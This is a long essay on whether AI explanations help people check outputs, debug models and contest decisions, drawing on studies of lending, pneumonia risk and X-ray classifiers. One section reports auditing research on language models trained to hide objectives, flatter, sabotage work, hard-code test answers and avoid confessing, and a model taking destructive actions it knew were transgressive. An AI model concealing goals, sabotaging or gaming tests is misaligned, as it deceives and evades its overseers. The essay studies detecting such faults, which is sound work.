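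Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, measure how much adding explanations to AI advice changes people's accuracy, in standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found an effect of 0.07 across 999 observations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. That interval is too wide to show that explanations add nothing to predictions, although this result is the source of that common claim. The analysis also counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation.

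*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included three times as many articles and 7,706 participants for this comparison. The effect was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, which is a gain of less than one percentage point if people's accuracy on a task typically varies by 10 points. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with no help at all, AI advice with explanations had a much larger effect of 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

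Explanations with an average effect near zero on accuracy can still have large effects on reliance. A meta-analysis that pooled only correct decisions would have counted the car-price explanations as a small success.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld explain these results by arguing that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached it.

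In their example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, in which finding a solution is slow but checking one is fast. Even here, the check can confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

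A reader can check an answer to a factual question if the AI quotes a trustworthy source that states it. But highlighting the enthusiastic opening of a film review doesn't establish that the review is favourable, because the critic may later call the film terrible. Both explanations pick out a piece of text, so the format doesn't determine whether a reader can check the output.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, then checked whether people and AI working as a team beat both the people alone and the AI alone. The team beat both in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24 cases it did not, and in the remaining three it did, but it performed just as well without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations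 counted as verifiable after the results were known.

Better evidence comes from experiments that varied the effort needed to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance, presumably because solving the maze took no more effort than checking the explanation. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to understand.

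People in these studies checked the AI's answers when checking was worth the effort, much as Dell'Acqua's mathematical model of recruiters assumes. This may also explain some of the failures in other experiments, since reading a paragraph about a short review saves little effort over reading the review itself.

Evidence about the case is different from an explanation of the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied less on the AI, while people who used its explanations more said they relied on it more. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone looking for evidence.

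The verifiability argument implies that, for many high-stakes decisions, an explanation can't show whether the AI's prediction is right. A loan file can't prove that the applicant will repay, and a defendant's record can't prove that they won't reoffend. Fok and Weld's list of failures includes bail, lending, reoffending and sepsis treatment. An explanation can still let people check the facts behind a prediction, such as a recorded debt. A loan officer who confirms that the debt is recorded correctly has ruled out one kind of error but still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay.

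Medicine is a mixed case, because a radiologist can at least examine a spot that an AI has marked and order a biopsy. An explanation can also expose an obvious blunder, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps in practice. An AI can make a mistake for a credible reason, and then the explanation looks fine. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis or, at best, has to start again from the scan.

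### Confidence, abstention and feedback

If the aim is to know how likely an output is to be right, the system could just state the probability. Many models already produce a confidence score, but the raw score is often wrong. Developers can correct it using examples that the model did not train on. If the model is right in only 80 per cent of the cases where it reports 95 per cent confidence, they adjust the score to 80 per cent. Bansal and colleagues made this kind of correction before showing participants the confidence scores, and adding explanations brought no significant further gain.

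A score of this sort takes seconds to read and needs no interpretation, but it is calibrated only for cases like those the developers used to correct it. A bank's score might be accurate for its customers as a whole and far too high for people who have just changed careers, and the loan officer can't tell this from the number. An explanation that includes the applicant's short time in the job at least gives the officer something to question.

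Language models can also report high confidence for poor reasons. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the humans agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates before making a final choice. When the humans and an AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance. However, teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when they had an explanation that cited particular clues in the question. But the features that made an explanation persuasive, such as quotations, were not the ones that predicted a correct answer.

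As with the used cars, the teams made their worst mistakes when one AI agreed with the humans' wrong first answer. The humans then failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

Fluent text can have a similar effect on its own. Koch describes a 301-participant experiment by Steyvers and others (2025) in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

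A system can also abstain, leaving doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the invented system that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases withholds its answer in the 200 where it is least confident, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. It is then right in 760 of the 800 cases it answers, or 95 per cent. It would have been right in 140 of the other 200, so abstaining improves the overall result only if people working unaided get more than 70 per cent of those right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got 72 per cent right on ordinary cases, and the doubtful ones are probably harder for people too. Abstention also does not prevent the 40 errors that the system makes with confidence.

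The trivia players could make a cruder choice of this kind by muting an AI, which stopped it from answering certain questions for the team. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with their AIs active. But teams made 73 per cent of these decisions later than the best moment, often after the AI had already lost them points. Muting blocks an AI's right answers along with its wrong ones, so these results are only indirect evidence about abstaining on individual cases.

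Feedback on past errors works more slowly, by teaching people where a system tends to fail. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. It compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

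An explanation might therefore be useless at first and useful after a hundred cases, once a person has learned which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. That would meet the first demand, since an explanation has to look different only to somebody who knows what to look for. However, the evidence is thin, because none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random and the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each review whether they were right, and explanations still added no benefit beyond confidence scores.

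Feedback is also hardest to get where the stakes are high. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its officers could learn to recognise bad approvals but not bad refusals, which are the errors that harm applicants. A radiologist who learns the biopsy results gets much better feedback, though usually only for patients who had a biopsy.

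### Whether better explanations would do better

Defenders of explanation can reply that the experiments tested poor explanations on the wrong people. Many of the experiments used highlighted words or lists of important features, which even specialists can misread. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. Results from crowd workers who spend 17 seconds on a beer review may not apply well to a judge who has an afternoon to study a case file.

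This view has some merit. The maze studies show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance, so the failures elsewhere are not inevitable. Some experiments may also have set people an impossible task. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and others that, in many studies, even an ideally rational participant could not have worked out the correct response from the information given. The car-price study was designed so that agreement between the two assessments carried no information, so it can show that people misread agreement, but not what they would have done with a signal that did predict errors.

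Bansal and colleagues directly tested whether better explanations help. They suspected that their automatic highlights were too crude, so they also tried explanations written by a person. For the logic questions, they condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote a similar argument for each wrong answer. Participants preferred the human-made explanations. But on the reviews, where the researchers could compare the two kinds, the human-made explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the automatic ones.

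The reason may be that these explanations were written well enough to make wrong answers convincing. In the invented example, better writing raises the share of wrong outputs whose explanation looks sound, perhaps from 30 per cent to 80, which makes a flawed-looking explanation less informative. Modern language models could make the problem worse because they write much more fluently than the systems in most of these experiments.

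A better explanation would have to show people when the case for an answer is weak. Bansal and colleagues tried this by having the AI also highlight the evidence for the other answer whenever its confidence was low. People rightly agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

The defence shows that explanations can sometimes help people judge an output. It gives much less support to the explanations that banks and hospitals can buy today, most of which describe the model. Anyone who sells an explanation as a safeguard against wrong outputs should have to show that it leads users to reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting more right ones. The neurosurgeons' heat maps have not passed that test, and it isn't clear that any explanation could for a loan or bail decision, because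 the outcome being predicted hasn't happened yet.

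## Correcting a model: finding the fault and fixing it

An explanation that doesn't help a loan officer may still help the bank's developers. They want to know where the model goes wrong in general, and they have time, access to the model and thousands of past cases to look through.

Correcting a model takes three steps: noticing that it fails, finding out why, and changing it so that the failure does not return. Testing reveals most failures. If a bank's model is inaccurate for people who have just changed careers, the bank will find this out by measuring the model's accuracy for that group, even if nobody can explain the model. An explanation helps with the first step only if it points to a failure that nobody thought to test for.

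Testing can sometimes reveal the cause of a failure too. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The moon's shape and colour probably caused the mistake, and a developer could check by showing the software other round, orange things. Few mistakes are that easy to diagnose. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain their causes, so explanations should be most useful for diagnosis. A developer can also learn from an explanation what to change, but can only find out whether the change worked by testing again.

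### The pneumonia model

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

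A less accurate method produced readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they told the researchers that the rule was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

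Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in 100 asthma patients die when they get intensive care, and that 20 in 100 would die if the hospital sent them home. A model that gives them a 5 per cent risk matches the records, but if a hospital uses that figure to decide whom to send home, four times as many of those sent home will die. Ordinary testing can't expose the problem, because the patients in the test data also got intensive care, so the model scores well. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model would be good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

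The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it. They could retrain the networks without the asthma patients, drop asthma from the inputs, or relabel the asthma patients as having died. They still rejected the networks, because nobody could tell what other similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

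Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions from 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each f is a graph of how the risk changes with one input or one pair of inputs, so a doctor can look through all 56. The model did not lose accuracy by being readable. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

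The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. A developer can repair the model by deleting that graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55 graphs. The graphs also exposed problems that nobody had recognised in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph had such an odd shape that Caruana and colleagues checked the data. They found no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the records gave every rate in that range as zero.

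This is the strongest case for explanation as a debugging tool, but the model's graph showed only the pattern. Doctors had to recognise that the pattern was dangerous and work out where it came from.

The repair also has limits. Deleting the graph makes the model ignore asthma, although an asthma patient at home is in more danger than average. The records can't show how much more, so whoever redraws the graph has to rely on judgement. Other inputs, such as wheezing, may still carry part of the old pattern. The test data can't confirm the repair either, because a model that correctly predicted higher risk for untreated asthma would probably score slightly worse on patients who had all been treated.

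### Faults that nobody suspects

Nobody can read an image classifier graph by graph, so developers turn to post hoc explanations. In an early demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a medical model with a similar fault, which was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. They asked whether explanations would reveal such a fault to somebody who did not already suspect it.

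To find out, they trained models with planted faults. They pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto every pre-puberty image in a training set of hand X-rays, then trained models to estimate bone age from the set. The tag has no medical meaning, but in this data it always identified the pre-puberty group. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups and counted how often the answer switched to pre-puberty. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

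They then tried three types of explanation. Feature attributions highlighted the pixels that supposedly mattered. Concept activation measured how far the output depended on a concept the user had defined in advance. The third type ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction.

When a hand X-ray carried the tag, the faulty model's attributions highlighted it. Their similarity to a perfect map, which would highlight only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the attributions for a normal model, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who trusted these maps could therefore conclude that the normal model was faulty. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and concept activation could not reveal a concept that nobody had thought to define.

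A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods gave maps for the faulty and normal models that were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39). So the fault changed the maps, but that is little help to a developer who has no normal model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

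| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for somebody without prior knowledge of the fault. That is slightly harsh, since two of the methods lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the normal model's. But a 3 is noncommittal, and a hospital needs somebody to reject the faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, says in its subtitle that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults of this kind.

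A developer who already suspects the tag can check more simply by pasting it onto some X-rays and seeing whether the model's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their models were faulty. Explanations would be most valuable before anyone has a suspicion, which is when these ones did worst.

### Planted faults in language models

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, with better tools and faults that are harder to find. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a known problem, and other people try to discover it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic ran earlier that year with four human teams. The model's objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and it had learned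 to conceal this.

Three of the four teams found the objective. It is less clear how much internal analysis helped. Sam Marks, one of the researchers, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to the internal tools.

People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess. The agent examined a model with a particular set of tools and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

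With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools also used only the model's behaviour. In one, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. A similar tool that made the model write the user's next message reached 53.2 per cent, and one that made it start its answer with chosen words reached 51.6 per cent.

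Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse. Their best results were on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. There they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger kind of training, the agent scored three or four points lower using these tools than using chat alone.

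Two of the planted behaviours show why. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards questions about regulation. But with either of two behavioural tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Unlike the doctors who saw the asthma rule, it didn't know enough to recognise the fault from what it was shown.

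The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might infer more from the same clues. The game also requires only naming the behaviour, not explaining why the model behaves that way or whether anyone could repair it.

If a model does not hide its fault, behavioural testing may be enough. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor reviewed the agent's reports and the most worrying conversations, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and scores flagged only one of the saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the few damning ones.

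### Internal analysis before release

Anthropic has since used internal analysis to diagnose a fault that nobody had planted. Its method, called a natural language autoencoder (Anthropic, 2026), uses two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains them together so that the descriptions capture more of what was in the activation. This doesn't guarantee that every description is true, so researchers still have to check them.

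An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains how the researchers found the cause. In one case, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker from early in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained English questions paired with foreign-language answers, which they later confirmed. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this data as the cause.

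Anyone who used the model could have noticed this problem, but the diagnosis came from internal analysis. It was specific enough for the researchers to search for the faulty training data, which a developer can change.

There is also some evidence that this method finds causes that other tools miss. In a benchmark that The Decoder describes, agents had to work out why a deliberately flawed model behaved as it did, without seeing its training data. They succeeded in 12 per cent of runs with the new method and almost never with conversation or sparse autoencoders. This is an advantage over behavioural testing, although most runs still failed.

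Internal analysis can sometimes narrow down the kind of fault. Claude Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's 2026 assessment reports evidence from the model's internals that it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. If that is right, more training on which actions are forbidden would probably not be enough, because the model already has that information.

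### When simpler methods do as well

The best-known negative results concern sparse autoencoders. If the features these autoencoders find match the concepts a model uses, the features should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. They trained their detectors on some ways of disguising such requests and tested them on others. As a baseline, they used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, fitted to labelled examples.

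The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Partly because of this, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Marks objects that the experiment tested a different idea, that a detector generalises better if it depends on only a few concepts. That idea could be false even if an autoencoder had found every concept in the model. The objection is fair, but there is more direct evidence against the autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though they accounted for about 71 per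 cent of the variation in the data.

Smith and colleagues did have one success with the kind of fault that Adebayo and colleagues had planted. The autoencoder features revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A detector could have learned to look for brackets, so the team cleaned the data. But they think they could have found the problem in simpler ways with more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods achieve similar results on this sort of task.

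Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that the DeepMind team has given up trying to understand models completely and now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. That is a sensible standard for debugging, since a developer doesn't need a complete account of a model to repair one fault in it.

### What a repair requires

To help correct a model, an explanation has to identify a cause that somebody can change, and a true explanation may not do this. Asthma seemed to protect patients because those who had it received intensive care. The researchers could not withdraw that care to get better records, but they could change the weight or the graph for asthma in the model.

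After changing the cause of a fault, a developer must check that the fault is gone on new cases, because the change may have fixed only the examples that revealed it. For example, a developer who removes the "MGH" tag from a hospital's X-rays should test the model on images from other hospitals, in case it has learned to use their tags too.

The change must also not cause other faults. The bank's model, for example, is right about 26 of 50 career changers and 874 of the other 950 applicants. Suppose an explanation correctly blames the heavy weight on years in the job, and the developer removes that input. On 1,000 new applicants with the same mix, the repaired model is right about 40 of the 50 career changers and 850 of the others. It is much more accurate for career changers, but its total mistakes rise from 100 to 110. A narrower change, such as lowering the weight on years in the job for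 career changers only, might have kept that improvement without adding mistakes for other applicants.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar problem in a language model. Strengthening the internal features associated with refusal, which was meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, made it harder to trick but lowered its performance on several unrelated benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe. Buijsman explains more generally that the parts of a neural network interact so much that it is hard to foresee what changing one of them will do.

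Orgad and colleagues would judge internal methods by much the same requirements, and they add that a repair should work better than standard alternatives such as prompting and further training. They consider precise repairs inside a model promising but "not yet fully practical".

### Whether better data would do the job

Developers can repair a model without an explanation of its faults by retraining it on better data. The bank could collect more records of career changers and might never need to know why the old model misjudged them. A hospital could train on X-rays from many sources, with tags spread evenly across the age groups, and the tags would stop being useful to the model even if nobody had noticed them. Retraining can therefore remove faults that nobody has diagnosed, which no explanation can do.

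It is hard to know which data would be better. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed the asthma pattern. Removing that pattern would have required records of asthma patients who had been denied intensive care, which no hospital could ethically produce.

Marks thinks internal analysis is most valuable in situations like this, where developers can't collect data that would separate a misleading cue from the right one. Another researcher doubted that this would happen in practice if developers put enough effort into creating the data. That may be true of language models, whose developers can write new examples, but not of medicine, where Caruana and colleagues say it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get unbiased data.

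Marks describes a classifier of people's biographies that relied on gender. Once researchers knew this, they could switch off the classifier's internal features for gender without any new labelled examples. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so internal analysis may not be the only way to fix such a fault.

A trivial fault in ChatGPT illustrates the risk of training a new model before finding the cause of a fault in the old one. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. A reward signal used to train the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI admits in *Where the goblins came from* that GPT-5.5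 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the new model had the same habit. OpenAI had to work around it by adding an instruction to its coding tool.

Anyone with the transcripts could have diagnosed the fault without looking inside the model, by counting the mentions of goblins under each personality. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of those mentions.

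## Correcting a decision: evidence that it was wrong

Repairing a bank's lending model helps future applicants, but it helps an applicant whom the bank refused last month only if somebody also reconsiders her case. To make the bank do that, she needs evidence that its decision was wrong.

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing evidence that a person can use to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. Revoking can mean reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. They distinguish contestability from two other purposes of explanation, justification and recourse. Justification concerns the use of a model for everybody, and developers and institutions must show that the model is reliable and fair. Recourse seeks a better decision next time, and an applicant refused by a bank relies on the bank's advice being honest. If she contests the refusal instead,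 she can't rely on the bank's honesty and has to find the error herself. The bank may prefer that she doesn't find it, since an error can reduce trust in the bank or expose it to a legal claim.

Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. A document that contradicts the bank's record of a debt meets the triggering standard, but it meets the overturn standard only if the right figure would have changed the outcome. (Huang and Grote's own definition requires only the triggering standard. They also assume, for simplicity, that the model decides alone. Where a loan officer has the final say, the applicant would need to know what the officer made of the score.)

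### What counts as a wrong decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe repayment in advance. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König use this gap to define two ways in which a decision can be right:

- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact, so the bank lends exactly when the person would repay.
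- A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the person's features warrant, so the bank lends exactly when p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true chance that somebody with features x repays, and τ is the lowest chance the bank accepts.

The bank doesn't know the future or p(x), so it lends when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate of p and x̃ is what its records contain about the person.

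Suppose the bank requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment. Of every 100 people with an applicant's features, 90 would repay, but the model estimates her chance of repaying at 70 per cent and the bank refuses her a loan. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but if she would have lost her job the next year and defaulted, it is normatively correct by luck.

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aims, not to morality. This is practical because most disputes never reach a court, and an applicant who shows that she would probably repay appeals to something the bank already wants. But under these definitions she cannot object that the threshold is too strict, or that the bank should ignore some feature however well it predicts repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on such ethical grounds, but do not address them.

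### Why most explanations prove only an error nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German records of 1,000 borrowers to test what explanations can prove. The tree refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks. The nearest counterfactual was a request for 1,382, so she would have got the loan if she had asked for 38 more. This looks absurd, and she might expect to win an appeal by citing it.

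She could argue that two requests so alike deserve the same answer. If she is right, the tree was wrong about one of them, since it gave them different answers, but her argument doesn't show which one. Perhaps the tree should have approved her request for 1,344. Or perhaps it should have refused the larger request too, in which case it was right to refuse hers and the error was an approval that nobody received.

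An invented model from the same paper shows that the second possibility can occur. Each person has one feature, a number between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend if it is at least 0.5. The model lends to people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses a person at 0.20 but would approve them at 0.26, although it should refuse them at both values.

LIME proves even less about whether a decision was wrong. For the same German applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if a larger loan made her more likely to repay. Suppose that a larger loan never raises the chance of repayment. If the tree's estimates were right for all applicants similar to her, they would never rise with the size of the loan, and a formula that slopes upwards could not fit them well. So if LIME's formula fits well, some of the estimates must be wrong. The proof requires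 that the error of the fit be smaller than the variation the positive weight produces, and that LIME vary the inputs independently. But a wrong estimate need not lead to a wrong decision. If the threshold is 50 per cent, a model that estimates 90 per cent when the true chance is 55 per cent still makes the right decision.

An anchor can conflict with a condition that people consider sufficient for approval. Suppose an anchor predicts refusal for a group with 95 per cent precision, so the model approves only 5 per cent of the group. Suppose also that anybody with a spotless payment record should get a loan. If more than 5 per cent of the group have spotless records, the model must be refusing some people it should approve.

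This last result applies only to people who fall outside the rule, as the person in the paper's counterexample does. If the applicant has a spotless record herself, and the rule really is sufficient, refusing her was wrong and she doesn't need the anchor to prove it. This exception may not matter much in practice, because sound rules of this kind are hard to find. Even a very high salary may not be a sufficient reason to lend if the applicant also has large debts.

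All three proofs depend on the human intuition being correct, and it often isn't. Two applicants may be almost identical and still deserve different decisions because one is 17 and the other 18.

Most models make errors on cases similar to most people's, so finding one does little to distinguish a particular refusal from others. The German tree, which Freiesleben and colleagues had let grow without limit, was an extreme case. It classified about 68 per cent of the test cases correctly, when approving everybody would have been right for about 70 per cent. Still, a refusal that turns into an approval when the applicant asks for 38 Deutschmarks more shows a serious possibility of error. It should trigger a review, though it isn't enough to decide the outcome.

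### Wrong data

The applicant has a stronger case if she can show an error in the bank's records. Suppose the applicant refused under the invented bank's original formula owes €6,000, not the recorded €15,000. Correcting the debt raises her score from −0.8 to 0.1, which is enough for the loan. To overturn the refusal, she has to prove that she owes €6,000 and show that the bank's own model gives her a passing score with that figure. The bank can hardly reply that the model is wrong about the corrected case, because it relied on the same model to refuse her. Not every error changes the decision. If she owed €9,000, her score would be −0.2 and the refusal would stand.

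An explanation may never reveal the wrong debt. The bank could truthfully tell this applicant that the smallest change that would have secured the loan was an income of 50 instead of 40, and she would have no reason to check the debt. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, she can work out that her actual ratio is already below it. But nothing ensures that she gets this counterfactual rather than another. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply ask her to confirm what it has on file.

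Showing a person the data used to decide about her takes less work than producing any explanation, and it covers every input, but it helps her find errors only in facts she knows. Freiesleben and colleagues mention credit histories with duplicate entries and court records that belong to somebody else with the same name. An applicant could recognise these errors if she saw them, but she usually sees only what she typed into the form.

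### Overlooked evidence

Even with an accurate record, a model can miss a fact that nobody asked about. A student whose professor accuses her of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. A model that judges only her submitted answers can't take these into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if they would change the decision that the evidence as a whole supports.

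The case for hearing this evidence is that someone who uses extra facts well can't do worse on average, because they could always ignore them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a version of this for the number of normatively incorrect decisions, but it fails for some thresholds other than 50 per cent. Suppose a bank requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment and can't tell 100 applicants apart, of whom 81 would repay. It lends to them all and makes 19 mistakes. New evidence then splits the applicants into two groups of 50, with 44 who would repay in the first and 37 in the second. The bank now lends only to the first group, so it makes 6 bad loans and 37 bad refusals, and its mistakes rise from 19 to 43. But using the evidence well can't raise the total cost of the bank's mistakes on average. Here it lowers that cost, because an 80 per cent threshold implies that a bad loan costs the bank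 four times as much as a bad refusal.

So more evidence can help the bank and hurt its applicants as a group. An applicant does better if she chooses what to submit, because she will submit only what helps her, but that also gives the bank a reason to read it sceptically. The bank usually has no model of how a new fact changes her chance of repaying, so she and the bank have to settle that by argument.

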